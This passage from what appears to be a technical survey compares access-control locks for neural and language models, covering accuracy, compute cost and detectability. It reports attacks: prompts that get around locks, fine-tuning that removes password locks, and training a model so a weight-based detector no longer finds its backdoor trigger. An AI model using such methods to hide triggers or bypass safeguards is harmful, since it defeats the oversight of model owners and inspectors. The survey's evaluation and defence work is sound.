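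The 180M model also has a proper baseline, an ordinary model with the same design and training data. After fine-tuning on Spanish, the keyed model had about the same loss as the baseline. On English, the tiered model needed about 6% more training steps than the baseline to reach any given loss. These comparisons use only loss, so they don't show whether particular public skills suffered.

The design also allows several access levels. El Feghali and colleagues gave one 180M-parameter model three keys, each covering a different 5% of the weights, and taught it German, Turkish and Spanish in turn. Each level also includes the languages of the levels below it. Public loss varied by less than 0.005 throughout, or about 0.5% in perplexity.

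### The cost of a second arrangement

Training both arrangements at every step roughly doubles the computation for pretraining. Training the keyed one only every twentieth step reduces the extra computation to about 5%. In a test on the 180M model, this didn't affect the public arrangement. The keyed arrangement came close to the loss it reached with full training, and it learned Spanish about as well afterwards. The 5% figure doesn't apply to the main results, which come from models with both arrangements trained at every step.

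Including the 6% more steps, matching the baseline's public loss would take about 1.05 × 1.06 = 1.11 times its computation with the schedule that uses less computation, and about 2.12 times with the full one. An owner who already has a finished model has to pretrain it again, so the extra computation is at least 111% of the original pretraining.

The extra computation happens when users load the key, and none is added per token after that. On an H100 graphics card, rearranging the weights took about 1 millisecond for the 180M model and 41 milliseconds for one with 30 billion weights. The timing for the 180M model used 880 swaps, but El Feghali and colleagues' formula for key size implies more than 2,000 swaps in the 5% key. Loading the full key may therefore take two or three times as long, which would still be negligible for most uses.

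A server that handles public and keyed requests with the same copy of the model would have to rearrange the weights each time it switched between the two. El Feghali and colleagues suggest leaving the weights in place and looking up their keyed positions during each calculation. That would remove the switching time but add a little work per token, and they haven't built or timed it.

The key for the 180M model could theoretically be as small as 5.85 KiB, although the key files in the experiments were larger. A LoRA adapter that learns Spanish about equally well takes up 3 MiB, or 1% of the model's size. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour. An owner can withhold an adapter, but a tiered model's public file already contains the restricted knowledge, so a leaked key unlocks every copy.

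### Finding the keyed weights

El Feghali and colleagues tested whether an inspector can find the keyed heads and neurons from the size of their weights. They scored the result with F1, which combines two proportions:

precision = keyed units found ÷ units flagged

recall = keyed units found ÷ all keyed units

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose 1,000 neurons are keyed and an inspector flags 800, 400 of them correctly. Precision is 50%, recall is 40%, and F1 is 0.44.

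In the experiment, the inspector knew how many units the key contained and which weights belonged together in each unit. The inspector ranked the units in each layer by size and flagged as many as the key contained, which makes precision, recall and F1 equal. Flagging the smallest MLP neurons gave an F1 of 0.543 on the model that had learned the biographies and 0.522 on a model that had learned Spanish, so just over half of the flagged neurons were keyed in each case.

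If the inspector flagged neurons at random, F1 would on average equal the share of neurons that are keyed. Three quarters of the key's weights are in MLP neurons, and those weights make up 3.75% of the model's weights. If the MLPs hold half of the model's weights, 7.5% of their neurons are keyed, so random flagging would give an F1 of 0.075. The best result is about seven times that.

The signal was weaker in the model with three keys. The best F1 over heads and neurons together was 0.413, although flagging the smallest attention heads alone gave 0.500. If the inspector was looking for the units of all three keys, chance for MLP neurons was also three times higher, at about 0.23.

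El Feghali and colleagues conclude that training several tiers partly hides the signal, but the single-key fine-tuning also included a small penalty on the keyed weights that the three-key fine-tuning left out. Such a penalty normally shrinks weights, which could be why the keyed neurons were unusually small. Training a single-key model without the penalty would show how much of the signal the penalty causes.

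To recover the key, an inspector who finds the keyed units must still work out which ones to swap with each other. A complete list of the neurons in 878 swaps leaves about 2^8,200 ways to pair them. Training may narrow these down, however. It updates a keyed neuron only in its keyed position, so the neuron's weights should suit the layer it moves to better than the layer where the file stores it. An inspector could look for such mismatches, but El Feghali and colleagues didn't test this.

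They also didn't test whether an inspector can tell a tiered model from an ordinary one. An inspector can spot a locked image classifier because it fails on ordinary images, but a tiered model works normally without its key, so it might be much easier to hide. A detection test on whole models would settle this.

### Attacks without the full key

El Feghali and colleagues gave an attacker half of the biographies and let them fine-tune the public arrangement. The attacker's model learned that half perfectly but recalled nothing from the other half, even after 100 passes through the data. Two models that had never seen the biographies did exactly the same, so the attacker gained nothing from the locked file. This is a better test than most attacks on image models because it compares the attacker's model with models that started without the hidden knowledge.

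It shows less about skills, because knowing one invented person's salary doesn't help to guess another's, whereas a model can learn something about Spanish in general from a little Spanish text. The attack should therefore be repeated on the Spanish and instruction-following models, again with a fresh start for comparison. For instruction-following, the lock may offer little protection, because the training data are public and the owner's fine-tuning took only about an hour and a half on eight graphics cards.

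In another test, the attacker knew part of the key. Recall of the biographies stayed near zero when the attacker had up to 90% of the swaps, then rose steeply. That is encouraging, but El Feghali and colleagues measured only whether the model produced the right tokens. Loss might fall gradually while the answers were still wrong, and an attacker who saw this could test guesses a few swaps at a time.

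They tried only these attacks and the search by weight size. They offer no proof of security and say that an attacker with more computing power might search for the swaps or study the model's internal activity. They also caution that much larger models could behave differently and that the three abilities only stand in for dangerous ones.

### Locks in prompts, internal values and adapters

*SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) puts a key of ten random tokens in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a user's message. Fine-tuning teaches the model to refuse restricted questions unless the key is present, and to answer all other questions with or without it.

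*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) describes a scheme that changes the values a language model computes just before it chooses a token. A small program scrambles these values by reordering, flipping and reflecting them. If the request includes the key, the program then reverses the scrambling exactly. In normal use, the server answers a request that lacks the key with a fixed block message and doesn't run the model.

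*LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) uses no secret key. The provider checks the customer's account and attaches an adapter for each feature the customer hasn't paid for, such as mathematics or summaries. Each adapter makes the model refuse requests for that feature. The scheme controls access only on the provider's server, because a stolen copy of the original model works without any adapter.

The published results cover the three measures unevenly:

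| Scheme | Results for authorised users | Extra computation | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered Language Models | all 400 biographies recalled | 5% to 100% per pretraining step; 1 to 41 milliseconds per load | F1 up to 0.543 for keyed units |
| SudoLM | 92.5 on medical questions, against 91.8 without a lock | not measured | not measured |
| K-OTG | 67% on maths problems, against 94% for the original model | 66% to 70% more time per token | not measured |
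| Locket | unlocked features at most 7 points below the original model | about 1 second per session | not measured |

*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes a different system, also called LOCKET. This one does use a key, a secret token at the start of the prompt. With the right token, the model uses an adapter that can reveal personal data, and otherwise it uses one that masks the data. In tests, the system picked the right adapter every time, and perplexity with the key was comparable to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

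### Utility and the choice of baseline

SudoLM's results show why a locked language model needs two baselines. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues taught Llama3-8B facts about invented authors and then locked some of them. The original model scored 65.2% on MMLU, the model with the new facts but no lock scored 62.7%, and the locked model without the key scored 61.3%. Learning the facts accounts for 2.5 points of the 3.9-point drop, and the lock accounts for the other 1.4. The loss from the lock is probably real, because MMLU has about 14,000 questions and a paired test of a 1.4-point difference would give a z of at least 1.9.

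Liu and colleagues report the lock's own performance as an F1 score, which here rewards the model for answering and refusing when it should. Llama3-8B scored 97.06% on the questions about authors, but a model that answers everything would score 95.24%, because the test has ten times as many questions to answer as to refuse.

The published precision and recall make it possible to work out how often the models answered restricted questions without the key:

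| Model | Medical questions | Questions about invented authors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.8% | 17% |
| Llama2-13B | 0% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.5% | 11% |

These answers may have been wrong, so the shares are not necessarily leaks. But Liu and colleagues list the result without a key only as "refusal", and an owner would want to know that one model answered about 69 of 400 questions it should have refused. When given random wrong keys, every model refused every time. Those keys didn't include nearly correct ones, such as keys with nine of the ten tokens right, so the result is little evidence of how the models would respond to them.

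Khan's tests are too small to measure utility. On grade-school maths problems, Llama 3.2 3B scored 66.7% with the key, while the original model scored 94.4%. Khan reports using about 20 problems, and the scores are consistent with 12 and 17 correct answers out of 18. The gap could be due to chance, since an exact paired test gives a p-value between 0.06 and 0.13, depending on how the mistakes overlap. On the same task, Qwen2.5 1.5B improved from 35% to 40%, a difference of one problem out of 20.

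Perplexity rose by about a fifth on both models. Khan attributes this to the fine-tuning that comes with the lock, but confirming it would require a model with the same fine-tuning and no lock. Without the key, perplexity was around a million, several times the number of tokens in either model's vocabulary, so the scrambled models did worse than guessing evenly among all tokens.

For Locket, He and colleagues measured each feature while locking others. Locked features always scored zero in the main tests, and unlocked ones mostly scored close to the original model. The largest drop was on Llama-3-8B, whose score on maths problems fell from 28% to 21% when the provider locked database queries and general knowledge. The paper's summary gives the loss as at most 7%, by which it means percentage points, so the customer loses up to a quarter of the correct answers in this case. He and colleagues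 attribute the loss to overlap between features, because the general-knowledge questions include mathematics.

The Locket paper also tests prompts designed to get around the lock. The strongest attack got past Locket in at most 5% of attempts, while a comparable password lock on one model failed in 88% to 97% of attempts. An attempt counted as a success if the reply contained no refusal words, so these rates don't measure how many replies were useful.

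### A benchmark that includes access control

In *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) test four useful applications of hidden triggers, including access control. A trigger in the system prompt unlocks medical answers, and without it the model gives a disclaimer or refers the user to a doctor. The trigger worked every time on three models and 82% of the time on Gemma-2-9B, and no model unlocked without it. Gemma's access control became much less reliable when the model contained all four triggers.

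These rates measure whether the model switches to its privileged mode, which begins with a fixed phrase, not whether its medical answers are correct. The benchmark also doesn't score triggers that are wrong or nearly correct.

Li and colleagues check general ability with five other tests, but some can hardly detect any harm. On one with two possible answers, every model scored exactly 50% in every task, the score expected from guessing. A test of whether film reviews are positive was more informative. Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% with access control and 86% with a safety trigger, although the paper describes the scores as nearly identical. The table of results doesn't include the original models, so readers can't tell which of the two changes affected the score more.

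Li and colleagues report computation cost only for training. Adding access control to Llama3.1-8B took 156 seconds and 26 GB of graphics memory. They call the triggers stealthy but report no detection test.

### Time per token and per session

Khan reports that K-OTG reduces throughput by about 40%, from 23.3 to 13.7 tokens per second on Llama and from 26.5 to 16.0 on Qwen. Equivalently, the time per token rises by 70% on Llama, from 43 to 73 milliseconds, and by 66% on Qwen. These percentages are easy to confuse when comparing papers.

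The arithmetic can't explain the slowdown. Three reflections of a list of about 3,000 values take fewer than 20,000 multiply-adds, while the rest of the Llama model needs about three billion per token. Khan attributes the delay to running the lock in Python, a slow language for this purpose, and expects specialised code to reduce it. Using one fixed scramble instead of a new one for each request made no difference. If the baseline ran without the fine-tuned adapter, the adapter may account for part of the delay.

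Locket adds its delay at the start of a session. Attaching an adapter takes about one second and removing it takes 0.02 seconds. K-OTG adds 30 milliseconds per token on Llama, so its total delay would exceed one second after 34 tokens, or about two sentences. This comparison applies if the provider prepares the model for Locket once per session. If customers with different locks share one copy, the provider may have to switch adapters between requests or keep several copies in memory.

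He and colleagues also report that the first token arrives after 3 milliseconds, however many adapters are attached. That is suspiciously fast, because their graphics card needs about 9 milliseconds just to read the 14 GB that a model with seven billion weights takes up at the usual 16 bits per weight. Either the model was heavily compressed or the timer stopped before the card had finished, so the result is weak evidence that adapters cause no delay.

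Liu and colleagues give no running times for SudoLM, but its design suggests that it adds very little computation. A ten-token key would lengthen a 500-token prompt by 2%, and a server can process the key once and reuse the result for later requests. *LLA* (2025), which ties a model to a key in the chip that runs it, describes its extra computation as minimal.

### What refusals and weights reveal

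K-OTG's block message and Locket's fixed notice that the customer is not authorised make the lock obvious. That is reasonable for a paid service, where customers should know why a request failed. SudoLM's refusals are more ambiguous, because ordinary language models also refuse some medical questions. Refusing a harmless question about an author's life would look stranger. A fair detection test would therefore compare SudoLM with unlocked models that refuse just as often.

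An inspector with the weights may be able to find part of a prompt key. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* compares a model with the original it came from and a few ordinary fine-tuned versions. It identified a token from the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. This suggests a risk for SudoLM, but the experiments didn't include access control, and knowing one of ten random tokens isn't enough to unlock a model. An owner could also hide the trace by training the model with a penalty on the statistic that the method uses. When this was tested, the method no longer found the trigger, and the backdoor worked as well as before.

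An inspector is unlikely to find a random key by trial and error. The detector in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) looks for unusual internal activity. It clearly recognised a password-locked Gemma-2 model when the prompt contained the password, but trying similar prompts didn't help, because an arbitrary password isn't close in meaning to other text. An inspector who has intercepted some prompts could use such a detector to pick out those that contain a key.

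An attacker may not need the key at all, because fine-tuning can often teach a password-locked model to answer without its password.

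## Weighing the three measures against each other

Choosing between two schemes is easy when one of them dominates the other, meaning that it is no worse on any measure and better on at least one. If every measure is scaled so that higher is better, the rule is:

A dominates B if Aᵢ ≥ Bᵢ for every measure i, and Aᵢ > Bᵢ for at least one

An owner has no reason to pick the dominated scheme if the comparison includes everything the owner cares about. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) illustrates this with six options for a fictional crisis response centre. Two of them look dominated, but the guide calls it premature to drop them because the table leaves out cost. A comparison of locks has the same problem if its visibility column is empty.

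### AuthNet and passports

Cai and colleagues report two figures for each scheme on each network:

| Network | Scheme | Legitimate accuracy | Reported extra inference time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | AuthNet | 85.58% | 0.90% |
| AlexNet | Passports | 89.22% | 11.52% |
| ResNet18 | AuthNet | 90.63% | 1.32% |
| ResNet18 | Passports | 89.67% | 17.65% |

On AlexNet, neither scheme dominates, because passports keep more accuracy and AuthNet adds less time. On ResNet18, AuthNet is ahead on both figures.

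AuthNet no longer dominates passports on ResNet18 when the comparison includes more of the evidence. If a program sets up the passport once and reuses the result, passports can add less overhead than AuthNet. A thief with a random key gets only about 10% accuracy from a passport-protected model, while a thief with no key gets 21.70% from one protected by AuthNet. AuthNet also requires at least as much extra training by the owner as passports do.

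The accuracy lead of 0.96 points is also uncertain. It is too large for the choice of test images to explain, since the smallest possible z is 2.2, but random variation in training could still explain it. Evaluators can decide in advance how small a gap counts as a tie, for example half a point of accuracy or 2% of running time.

### One scheme, many settings

AuthNet's owner chooses how many channels carry the key's signal, how strong that signal should be, and where to divide the network. Cai and colleagues varied these settings on VGG13, whose baseline accuracy is 87.87%:

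| Setting | Legitimate accuracy | Unauthorised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Default: 10 channels, target activation 2, gate layer 9 | 86.95% | 23.03% |
| Target activation 50 | 81.05% | 11.60% |
| 80 of 256 channels | 84.62% | close to 10% |
| Gate layer 12 | 78.75% | 77.93% |
| 150 channels over three layers, target activation 30 | 83.16% | 39.09% |

Raising the target activation helps the tail detect the key's signal and reject plain images. Unauthorised accuracy stays above 50% with a target below 1 and falls to 17.83% with a target of 3. At a target of 50, however, the key distorts the feature map so much that the tail classifies keyed images less accurately too.

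Using more channels also strengthens the signal, but the classifier can spare only a limited number. VGG13 can spare quite a few. Cai and colleagues found that pruning half of the gate layer's neurons lowered accuracy by only 1.42 points, which helps explain why taking over 80 channels has a fairly small effect.

Moving the gate layer to position 12 almost removes the lock, since accuracy with and without the key differs by less than a percentage point. The tail then has only two convolutional layers to recognise the key and classify the image. The search for the key also gets harder, because corrections must pass back through more layers to reach the image.

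Some of these settings beat others on both accuracies. The default beats gate layer 12 and the three-layer version, although the three-layer version spreads the bits to hide them. Using 80 channels is probably better than a target of 50, because it gives 3.57 points more legitimate accuracy and locks out unauthorized users about as well.

The default may be a poor choice. With the gate layer at position 3, unauthorised accuracy was 15.68%. Cai and colleagues report legitimate accuracy above 86.95% at the earlier positions, which would mean position 3 dominates the default. But they also mention a drop of about 2% at position 3, which would make it a trade-off. They recommend splitting the convolutional layers 2:3 between head and tail, whereas the default splits them 3:2.

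Apart from the three-layer version, the settings were changed one at a time, so an untested combination might do better than any row in the table. An evaluator should look for such combinations and plot legitimate against unauthorised accuracy for each scheme, leaving out dominated settings, because the resulting curve describes the scheme much better than a single point does.

The passport method has several versions too. The unlocked V2 compares well on computation at inference, but Fan and colleagues found that it increased ResNet-18's training time by 116%.

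### Comparing locks of equal strength

Comparing the schemes fairly requires first tuning them to the same unauthorised accuracy, because a looser lock usually leaves more accuracy for authorised users. Watermarking generated text poses a similar problem, since a stronger watermark is easier to detect but harms the text more. In *WaterBench*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2023) adjusted four methods until each detected about the same share of watermarked texts, then froze the settings and measured text quality. Target rates of 70% and 95% gave significantly different results. They warn that without this step, one method can easily appear better than another. *WaterSearch* (2025) still uses the 95% target.

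For locks, the steps would be:

1. Choose a target, such as unauthorised accuracy within two points of random guessing.
2. Adjust each scheme on a separate set of images until it reaches the target with the smallest loss of legitimate accuracy.
3. Freeze the settings and measure accuracy, computation and visibility on the same protected models.

Passports already meet this target when the wrong keys are random, but AuthNet would need a tighter setting than its default. On VGG13, raising the number of channels from 10 to 80 lowered legitimate accuracy by 2.33 points. If ResNet18 behaved similarly, AuthNet would go from leading passports by 0.96 points to trailing them by more than a point. Nobody has published this comparison, so the present figures don't show which scheme keeps more accuracy at equal strength.

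Two locks that match on one figure may not be equally strong on others. In *WaterBench*, the four methods detected between 94.1% and 96.7% of watermarked texts overall on one model, but between 83.8% and 95.8% on tasks where both the questions and the answers were short. Two locks that reject plain images equally well may likewise differ greatly against forged keys. If good attacks on both schemes exist, it is therefore better to match the locks on the highest accuracy that attackers reach with the same data and effort.

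### A decision procedure

British government guidance offers a useful order for such decisions. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) tells analysts to discard options that miss a minimum standard, then look for a dominant option, and weigh the criteria only if none emerges. Adapted to authentication schemes, the procedure is:

1. Describe the attacker and the users. Set limits for unauthorised accuracy, the attacker's gain, the accuracy drop and the extra computation, and for visibility if secrecy matters.
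2. List the candidates, including simple alternatives such as keeping the model on a server.
3. Tune the schemes to equal strength, and mark each requirement as met, failed or untested. Discard the failures. An untested requirement needs a test before the owner relies on the scheme.
4. Remove dominated schemes.
5. Describe what remains in ordinary units. "3.64 points more accuracy for about 11% more time" is often enough for an owner to decide.
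6. If it isn't, apply weights that the owner wrote down before seeing the results, then check whether modest changes to them alter the winner.

The minimum requirements come first because, with a weighted total alone, a scheme could win on speed and legitimate accuracy even if its lock didn't work. The Government Analysis Function warns that adding up weighted scores is valid only if the trade-off between two criteria doesn't depend on a third. Locks don't meet this condition. An owner might give up a point of legitimate accuracy to save computation when the lock works, but would have no reason to accept lower accuracy or extra computation when it doesn't.

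Weights also have to refer to definite ranges. In the government's example of buying a family car, safety is very important but should get little weight if the cars are about equally safe. An owner can fix the ranges in advance, for instance by giving 60% of the weight to reducing the accuracy drop from 3 points to zero and 40% to reducing the extra time from 20% to zero.

With these weights and the reported AlexNet figures, AuthNet scores 49 out of 100 and passports score 77 (counting their gain in accuracy as a drop of zero). AuthNet scores higher only if accuracy has less than about 40% of the weight, so an owner who chose the weights after seeing the figures could make either scheme come out ahead.

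A small change in weights can change which option wins. In the government supplement's worked case, Option A leads Option C by 85 to 78.5, but C wins by 83 to 82.5 when the weight of one criterion rises from 50% to 60% and two others fall by 5 percentage points each. The scores matter just as much. An earlier table in the supplement gives C a score of 40 instead of 80 on the first criterion, and with that score A would have won under both sets of weights.

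### Three owners

Suppose an owner puts a ResNet18 in a phone app that sorts photographs into ten classes, one photograph at a time. The owner allows at most 25% accuracy without the key, a 2-point drop in accuracy with the key, and 5% extra operations per photograph. The phone's ordinary memory must also never hold an unlocked model between photographs.

AdaLoc fails the memory requirement because it runs as an ordinary network once unlocked. Passports also fail it if the program stores the scales and shifts. If the program instead recomputes them for each photograph and keeps the passport in an enclave between photographs, passports meet the requirement but add 48% to the operations. AuthNet meets all four requirements according to the published figures, so it is the best choice with existing methods. If a more efficient passport program added only about 3%, this choice would need to be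 reconsidered.

An owner who also wants protection against someone who watches the phone's memory during a query would have to reject all three schemes. An attacker who sees two images before and after keying can generally recover AuthNet's key, and the passport network's scales are in memory while it runs. The owner would then have to hide the whole computation or keep the model off the phone.

Now suppose the same network runs on the owner's server, processes queries in large batches and is updated every month. The owner mainly fears that an employee will copy the file from storage, and considers the copy in the server's memory safe. Customers know that they need an account, so the owner ignores visibility. The owner will accept an accuracy drop of up to half a point and up to 1% extra time per query.

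AuthNet fails on accuracy, with a drop of 0.78 or 1.37 points depending on the baseline. Passports might pass, because their reported drops range from 0.23 to 1.74 points. AdaLoc is the leading candidate because it leaves the unlocked network's accuracy unchanged, adds no computation per query and lets the owner send out updates as new keys. However, its resistance to fine-tuning has not yet been usefully tested. The employee would get 95% of the weights and might also have access to training data, so the owner should try a fine-tuning attack under those conditions before choosing AdaLoc.

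For the third case, suppose an owner releases a language model for anyone to download but wants to restrict one ability, such as answering medical questions. The public version has to work without a key, which rules out locks that disable the whole model. El Feghali and colleagues' Tiered Language Models meet this requirement. But an owner with a finished model would have to pretrain it again, and an inspector can find about half of the keyed neurons by the size of their weights.

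A simple alternative is to publish an ordinary model and give authorised users a separate adapter for the restricted ability. In the Spanish experiment, an adapter worked about as well as the hidden model. It needs no new pretraining, and the public file contains no hidden ability for an inspector to find. Its main disadvantage is that it is much larger than a key, so it is the better choice unless the key has to be tiny. With either scheme, one leaked key or adapter would open the restricted ability to everyone who has the public model.

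### When one measure is missing

A combined score is less informative than it looks if nobody has measured visibility. Suppose an owner gives accuracy 40% of the weight, and computation and visibility 30% each. One scheme scores 100 on accuracy and 0 on computation, while another scores 0 on accuracy and 100 on computation. The first leads by 40 points to 30, but visibility could add up to 30 points to either total, so either scheme could win.

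Averaging only the available scores can penalise researchers for running a test. Suppose scheme A scores 80 on accuracy and 90 on computation but has no visibility result, so its average is 85. Scheme B scores 85 on accuracy, 95 on computation and 40 on visibility in a detection test, so its average is about 73. B ranks lower even though it scores higher on both shared measures, and A might have scored below 40 in the same test.

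Benchmark research has found the same problem on a larger scale. In simulations, *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) found that rankings by simple average became less accurate as more scores were missing and the tests differed more in difficulty. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) examines how missing results change the weights each model receives. In the example with weights of 40%, 30% and 30%, leaving out visibility raises accuracy's weight to 57% and computation's to 43%. Leaving it out for only some schemes means judging them by a different standard from the rest.

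Complete data wouldn't always produce a clear ranking either. Suppose three schemes rank A, B, C on accuracy, B, C, A on computation, and C, A, B on visibility. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A on two of the three measures each, so majority comparisons produce no winner. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) shows that majority comparisons do give consistent rankings under certain conditions. One is that the schemes can be placed on a line so that, on every measure, schemes rank lower the further they are from the top scheme on either side. An evaluator can check whether this condition holds but can't assume that it does.

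### What to report

Xue and colleagues note in their survey that the field lacks a systematic evaluation method. Their criteria also include practical matters that the three measures leave out, such as how many users a scheme supports and whether the owner has to train the network from scratch.

The table below can serve as a reporting form. Its entries are for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and come mostly from the AuthNet paper. The unauthorised accuracy for passports comes from Fan and colleagues, and the attack on passports comes from Chen and colleagues, who used their own networks. The fresh-training figures are probably too low because they come from networks trained with some wrong labels.

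| What to report | AuthNet | Passports (V1) |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | 10 of 256 channels, target activation 3, gate layer 6 of 9 | passports in the last group of convolutional layers in Fan and colleagues' version |
| How the owner adds the lock | retrains the tail of a finished network | trains the network with passports |
| Number of different keys tested on one model | 1 | 1 |
| Baseline accuracy | 92.00% or 91.41% | 91.41% |
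| Legitimate accuracy | 90.63% | 89.67% |
| Accuracy drop, with interval | 1.37 or 0.78 points, no interval | 1.74 points, no interval |
| Accuracy without the key | 21.70% on plain images | about 10% with random passports |
| Accuracy with a nearly correct key | not measured | not measured |
| Best attack, with share of training data | 71.13% with 5% | 92.11% with 10% |
| Fresh network with the same share | 57.2% | 67.8% |
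| Owner's extra training | 124% of one baseline training | 15%, or 115% if a finished network already exists |
| Extra work per load | none | passport set-up, if the program stores the result |
| Extra time per query | 1.3% | 13.9% if set-up is repeated every 10,000 queries |
| Timing conditions | two RTX 3090 cards, batch size not stated | same |
| Key size | 16 kilobytes | about 0.3 megabytes |
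| Energy | not measured | not measured |
| Detection rate for the lock, at a stated false-alarm rate | not measured | not measured, but the file lacks scales and shifts |
| Success in finding the lock's location | not measured | not measured, but the special layers are easy to find |
| Visibility of the key in images | no PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS | not applicable |
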